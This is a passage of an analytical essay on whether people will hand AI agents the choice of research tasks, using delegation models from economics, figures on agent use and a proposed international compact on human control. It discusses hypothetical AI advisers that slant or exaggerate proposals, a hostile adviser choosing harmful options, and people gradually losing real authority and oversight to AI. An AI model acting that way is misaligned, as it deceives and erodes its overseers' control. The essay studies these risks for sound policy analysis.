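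Scoring choices this way would take years when their results depend on adoption or misuse. Researchers could use past cases instead, such as earlier switches to new encryption methods, but the outcomes are probably in the training data of today's models.

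## Pressures to hand over the choice, and what resists them

People may hand over the choice of tasks long before anyone can show that AI systems choose well. An AI system may know more than they do, there may be too many choices to consider, and a rival may hand over its choices first. People may also come to matter less to the companies and governments that make the choices. Some writers conclude that delegation is inevitable, but whether they are right depends on which choices each pressure affects.

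### Formal and real authority

A manager can have the last word on every decision in a department and still control hardly any of them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A manager who doesn't know the options often does best to approve whatever a well-informed employee suggests, which gives the employee real authority. Overload and urgent deadlines can shift real authority to employees without any change in the rules.

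Aghion and Tirole also explain why a manager might give up the formal right. Suppose a good project is worth 1 to the manager, who finds one with probability 0.3. The employee finds a favourite project with probability 0.5, and that favourite is also good for the manager 80 percent of the time. A manager who keeps the last word uses their own project when they have one and otherwise approves the employee's, which is worth

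0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58

Giving the employee the last word is worth 0.55, because the employee's favourite then wins whenever both have found a project. But employees have more reason to look for one when nobody can overrule them. If the employee's chance of finding a project rises from 0.5 to 0.8, handing over the choice is worth 0.70.

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving up formal authority is that it encourages a subordinate to search for good projects. That reason is weak for an AI system, since its users can pay for the computing and tell it to search. A company therefore loses little by requiring a person to approve every choice, though that person has real control only when they know enough to refuse.

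### An adviser who knows more

Handing over the choice can also be worthwhile because the adviser has better information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with asking the adviser and then deciding.

Suppose a person must decide what share of next year's computing to spend on defensive software. The right share, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the person chooses a share a, the loss is

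(a − t)²

An AI adviser knows t exactly but always wants a share 0.1 higher than t, and the person knows this. If the person decides alone, their best choice is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Asking first helps less than one might expect. The adviser has a reason to exaggerate, so the person can't take a precise figure at face value. The most the adviser can credibly convey is whether t is below or above 0.3. The person then chooses the middle of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When t is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so it gains nothing by lying about which side t is on. The average loss is

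(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031

If the person hands over the decision, the adviser chooses t + 0.1 and the loss is always 0.01, a third of the loss from asking. Handing over beats deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. Asking becomes useless at a bias of 0.25, so between 0.25 and 0.29 a person does better by handing the decision to an adviser whose advice would have given them no information. Dessein found more generally that handing over is better than asking unless the conflict of interest is too large compared with the person's uncertainty.

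All of this assumes that the person knows the adviser's bias, which is in dispute for AI systems. Suppose there is a chance h that the adviser is hostile and chooses whichever end of the scale is further from t. A hostile choice loses 0.58 on average, so handing over the choice is better than deciding alone if h is below about 13 percent. The limit is that high because no choice in this example can lose more than 1. If a hostile choice lost 10, the limit would fall to about 0.7 percent.

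The argument from information is therefore strongest where a bad choice can do little harm, such as in choosing the order in which to prove one repository's specifications. It also requires an adviser that knows more than the people it advises. Current models have shown little skill at ranking research proposals before anyone has tried them, so people have less to gain from handing over those choices.

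### Too many choices to make

OpenAI's researchers each ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, which Infobae reports was 11 times as much as in May. At eight hours to a workday, that is about 46 hours of agent work. If each assignment keeps an agent busy for three hours, a researcher has to choose about 15 assignments a day. At ten minutes each, choosing them takes 2.5 hours.

Suppose the researcher never has more than 2.5 hours for this:

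| Agent-workdays per day | Choices per day | Hours needed at ten minutes each | Share the researcher can consider properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 15 | 2.5 | all |
| 11.4 | 30 | 5 | half |
| 22.8 | 61 | 10 | a quarter |
| 45.6 | 122 | 20 | an eighth |

The researcher has the same formal authority in every row. But if they approve every choice they have no time to consider, the agents have real authority over seven out of eight choices in the last row.

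An elevenfold rise in five months means doubling about every six weeks. That pace can't last long, because somebody has to pay for the computing that agents use. But some researchers may already be well past the first row. OpenAI puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. If the median researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays and running time rose in line with spending, a researcher at the 90th percentile would have about 146 choices a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take 24 hours. Researchers at that level must be setting longer assignments, thinking about each one for less time, or letting agents divide up the work.

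The three-hour figure is an assumption. In a separate analysis of how people use its agents, OpenAI estimated that by May 2026 about 70 percent of users had made a request that would take a person more than an hour. The share asking for more than eight hours of work was small but growing fastest. These estimates suggest that long assignments are common, but they don't give the average length, and an agent may need much more or less time than a person.

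Longer assignments are also the simplest reply to the argument from volume. If assignments double in length whenever the amount of agent work doubles, the researcher still makes 15 choices a day, but each one covers more work. This is realistic because agents are getting better at longer tasks.

### Choosing programmes instead of tasks

Many scientists expect their work to change in this way. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist whom Google DeepMind quotes, thinks research will shift from hands-on execution to "high-level orchestration". Scientists would start the day by reviewing what their agents had done overnight and adjusting the direction.

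People who choose whole programmes instead of individual tasks may have lost control, or may just exercise it at a higher level. Heads of research have never chosen every experiment, yet they are still considered in control of their laboratories. But a broad choice leaves much open. Picking one programme from a list of 100 settles about 7 bits of information, while picking 60 tasks, each from a list of 100, would settle about 400. The agents make the remaining choices, many of which may not matter.

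Whether it matters that an agent chooses the tasks depends on the programme. "Prove these 79 specifications" leaves the order to the agent, and a poor order mostly wastes time. "Make the world's encryption safer" could cover both the migration software and the attack from the earlier example, where releasing the software first was worth 7 and releasing the attack first was worth −2. A person who had chosen only the programme would not have chosen which to release first.

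People have moved control upward, rather than lost it, if the different ways of carrying out a programme have about the same effect on the world, or if people would notice a harmful approach in time to stop it. A programme's description can rule out some harmful approaches in advance, for example by forbidding agents to publish any attack on encryption that people still use.

### The pile of untested ideas

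AI can also produce thousands of research ideas, more than any laboratory can test. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, Buntz (2025) reported that Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist at Google, thought the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

A year later, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) provided survey evidence for this in *AI in Science*. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. They also said they wanted much more verification of AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages.

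A growing backlog that nobody has time to read is a reason to let AI rank the candidates, but people can also ignore most of it. A laboratory with 1,000 hypotheses and room for ten experiments loses something only if the rest include better ideas than the ten it would have tested anyway, and if a ranking system could find them. The survey can't show how good the untested hypotheses were.

For formally specified tasks, the checker does much of the testing that is slow in laboratories, so the backlog is more likely to consist of verified results whose importance nobody has judged. OpenAI's unnoticed theorem about circuits was one such result. A person may then prefer to have AI search the finished results for important ones, which is safer than letting it decide what to work on next.

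AI also frees some of the time that choosing takes. The scientists in the survey said that it saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. Seven hours is enough for 42 ten-minute choices, roughly 40 percent of the about 106 that an OpenAI researcher running agents at October's rate would face in a week.

### Competitors who hand over first

A company that wants its staff to keep choosing may still worry about a rival that lets AI choose. The best-known argument of this kind is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It distinguishes a *tool AI*, which only supplies information while people approve and carry out every action, from an *agent AI*, which acts on its own. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because they are worth more economically when nobody has to wait for a person. Branwen also argues that agents become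 more intelligent, because a system learns faster when it can choose which data to study, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

Branwen's point about learning applies to choosing tasks. A theorem prover will probably improve faster if it picks practice theorems just beyond its present ability than if it waits for a person to pick them. A developer who insisted on choosing every practice problem would fall behind.

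*Tools want to become agents* gives a different argument. Suppose people ask a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI system itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. Someone who asks for the best portfolio of 100 tasks could get back a one-item plan to let the system choose the tasks.

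The companies also have commercial reasons. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them.

Critics of Branwen's argument reply that autonomy comes in degrees. High-speed trading programs act without anyone's approval, but their owners tightly limit what they may do. A system that picks its own training examples has far less autonomy than one that runs a company. This reply works well for provers, because choosing practice theorems that nobody will publish is close to a closed task. A developer can leave that choice to the prover and still decide which results to seek for use and which to release. A cautious company can therefore get most of the gain in learning as well.

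A company that waits for people to choose its agents' tasks loses less speed when the tasks are longer. If an agent waits ten minutes for a person to choose each three-hour assignment, it works for 180 of every 190 minutes, a loss of about 5 percent. If each assignment takes ten minutes, the agent loses half its time. For a three-month project, a full day of deliberation adds about 1 percent. People can also choose the next assignment while the agent is finishing the current one, so that it doesn't wait at all. Competition over speed is therefore a strong reason to let AI choose short tasks but a poor reason to let it choose large projects.

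Quality may become a stronger reason to hand over the choice. If AI systems chose projects worth 30 percent more, a company that refused their choices would forgo that gain on every project, however long. It could still ask for the AI's ranking and leave the decision to a person, who would usually follow the ranking. The company would then keep most of the gain and the person would keep formal authority, but most of the real authority would pass to the AI.

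People still set research priorities at OpenAI, but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. Competition may be one reason for the goal, though no rival has forced it on the company. OpenAI writes that its reports on research acceleration do not mean it intends to pursue fully automated self-improvement.

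### Losing influence a little at a time

People could also lose control over what gets built without deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and four colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen even if each step may look sensible and no AI system seeks power.

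The changes can also reinforce one another. A company that makes its money with AI can use that money to influence the law, and weaker laws can speed up the replacement of workers. People who no longer earn much or pay much tax have less influence to resist with. A House of Lords Library briefing describes a related danger from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, "passive loss of control", in which people stop properly overseeing AI systems.

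Research has long depended on people in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose a harmful project needs 20 specialists, only 30 people in the world are qualified, and half of them refuse to work on it. The project stops, even if its funder has unlimited money. If AI can do the specialists' work, the funder no longer needs their consent. Many other people have then lost an unwritten veto, even though the funder's formal authority hasn't changed.

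Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the paper that he doubted this would happen if it were easy and inexpensive to make each AI system do what its designers intended. People could then use loyal, capable AI systems to notice their own loss of influence and defend their interests. Greenblatt worried more that some people would use AI to take power from others. Kulveit later compared many such replies to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem moves to whichever shell nobody is looking under. Even if every AI system is loyal to its owner, competition between the systems can produce a result that few owners want.

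Greenblatt's reply is persuasive in the case of people who own or control such systems, but weaker for the specialists in the example, whose influence came from being hard to replace. An AI adviser can tell them that they have lost this influence but may be unable to restore it. However, cheap provers also let more people choose what to work on. The student who built the Left to Solve website set thousands of agents working on open problems without needing a grant committee. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect that power over research will move to people with computing resources than that everyone will lose it.

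### Few choices are large

These pressures wouldn't matter much if people could keep the most important choices and hand over the rest. A laboratory may start only 20 major programmes in a year. If a committee spent 40 hours on each, every member would spend 800 hours, less than half a working year. Agents could do twice as much work without adding to those hours.

Some choices that seem minor turn out to matter. Suppose 1,000 researchers together make 15,000 choices a day, one in 1,000 deserves attention, and a filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. People would have to examine about 760 choices a day, which at ten minutes each is full-time work for 16 people. A laboratory of that size could spare them. But the filter would still miss an important choice on most days, and it would do worse on tasks that are dangerous only in combination.

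### What a veto costs

People can also keep control by letting AI choose tasks while reserving the right to veto. For verified artifacts, a veto wastes little money, because finding a proof may cost only a few hundred dollars and people can decide afterwards whether to release it.

The less obvious cost is that a veto changes what the adviser proposes. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves a person worse off than handing over completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The example with a bias of 0.1 shows why. Suppose the person can accept the adviser's proposal or fall back on a share of 0.5. In one equilibrium of this game, the outcomes are:

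| Right share, t | Outcome |
|---|---|
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | the fallback, 0.5 |
| between 0.6 and 0.8 | the adviser proposes 0.9 and the person accepts |
| anywhere else | the adviser proposes t + 0.1 and the person accepts |

When t is 0.65, the adviser prefers 0.75. But the person would refuse that proposal, because the adviser would also make it for some lower values of t, where the person prefers the fallback of 0.5. The adviser therefore proposes 0.9. The person accepts because, given that proposal, t averages 0.7, which is equally far from 0.5 and 0.9. The veto improves results when t is near the fallback but worsens them when t is somewhat higher. The average loss is 0.015, compared with 0.01 when the person hands over the choice completely.

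This is still half the loss from asking and then deciding. Dessein's exception also covers the case that people worry about most with AI, an adviser whose aims are very different from theirs. An organisation that isn't sure of its AI system could reasonably accept a loss of 0.005 per decision as insurance. But the insurance works only if somebody has the time and knowledge to recognise a proposal worth refusing, and both shrink as the number of choices grows.

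### Reserving decisions by rule

A fixed rule can do better than a veto. In the same example, suppose the adviser may choose any share up to 0.9, and people reserve the choice of anything higher. When t is above 0.8, the adviser wants more than 0.9 but must choose 0.9, which is closer on average to the right share than the share it wants. The loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087. Holmström proved that no other set of permissions does better in this setting.

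The rule works because the person announces it beforehand and never has to judge a particular proposal, so the adviser gains nothing by slanting its proposals to win approval. It also takes no more work to apply as the number of proposals grows. An AI company could reserve for a person any decision to release a result that weakens encryption now in use, raise an agent's budget beyond some limit, or change the rules themselves. Such rules cover only what their writers foresaw, and the person making the reserved decisions still faces the same pressures as before.

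### Purposes that people dispute

In Dessein's model, the adviser knows the right answer, but choices about purposes often have no right answer. Suppose one group wants to spend 20 percent of the computing on defensive software and another wants to spend 80 percent, because they care about different things. Any share that even a perfectly informed adviser picks will miss at least one group's target by 30 percentage points or more. The adviser can tell them what each share would achieve, but the argument for handing decisions to whoever knows more doesn't cover whose aims should count.

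Such choices need legitimacy, meaning that the people affected accept that the right person or body made them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that elected governments must make the fundamental decisions about AI (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). At the same meeting, President Trump rejected any attempt at global control of the technology. They disagreed about which governments should decide what, but neither proposed leaving the decisions to AI.

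Legitimacy protects formal authority better than real authority. A parliament could vote on a research budget that AI systems had drafted, explained and compared with alternatives the systems had chosen. The vote would be legitimate, but the parliament might have little real influence on the budget. People who can't agree on a purpose may also leave it vague, and then whoever chooses the tasks has to make it specific.

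### Would the British proposal cover the choice of tasks?

On 30 November 2026, Burnham called for international agreement that people must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
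- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

None of these guardrails requires people to choose the tasks. A company could let an AI system pick every theorem and program and still meet the first guardrail by watching the system for faults and keeping the power to switch it off. The guardrail about science and medicine comes closest, because it concerns what AI is for, but it doesn't specify who chooses particular projects to serve that purpose.

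Burnham also told members of parliament that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Taken literally, this would cover the choice of research tasks inside an AI company, but not a bank that let AI decide which of its programs to verify or a mathematics institute that let AI choose which theorems to prove. Even inside an AI company, a person who approved 122 tasks a day without reading them might meet the requirement.

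In a letter to Burnham quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the AI Security Institute, Britain's government body for testing AI, warned that there is no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. Those standards could show where real authority lies if they required companies to record who proposed, ranked and approved each large project. But Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and Burnham hopes to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. By then, the researcher with 15 choices a day would have about 120, even if the amount of agent work doubled only every four months.

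### How far each pressure reaches

An AI system can take over five parts of the choice, each giving it more influence than the one before:

1. *Executing*: it carries out a task that a person chose.
2. *Proposing*: it suggests tasks.
3. *Ranking*: it puts the candidates in order.
4. *Approving*: it decides which tasks go ahead.
5. *Setting ends*: it decides what the portfolio is for.

The pressures reach further along this scale when the choices are small and easy to reverse:

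| Pressure | Small, reversible choices | Large or irreversible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | approving | proposing, and ranking if AI forecasts improve |
| Volume | approving | proposing |
| Competition | approving | ranking, if AI chooses better than people |
| Loss of human influence | approving | possibly setting ends |

AI systems already propose and carry out tasks, and agents that start subagents also approve small ones. Delegating choices like these is close to inevitable, because careful human review would be a greater burden than most of the mistakes it would prevent. An organisation could refuse to delegate them, but it would put itself at a real disadvantage for little extra safety.

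The volume of decisions puts much less pressure on people to hand over large choices, because there are few of them. Better information is a good reason to let AI propose and rank large projects, but the chance of a hostile and very harmful choice is a reason not to let it approve them. Competition could push companies to hand over approval too if AI systems began to choose clearly better projects. Even then, people at a company could keep approving projects, which would take a day or two each. Finding people able to disagree with the AI's ranking would be harder.

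Information, volume and competition give people no direct reason to let AI set goals. A company can use the best forecasts, run any number of agents and outpace its rivals while people decide what the work is for. Gradual disempowerment could eventually leave AI setting the goals, since institutions that no longer needed people might stop consulting them. Vague instructions could have the same effect much sooner. A person who tells an automated researcher to "make AI research go faster" has set a goal, but the system has to decide which kinds of research count, how much risk is acceptable and when to stop.
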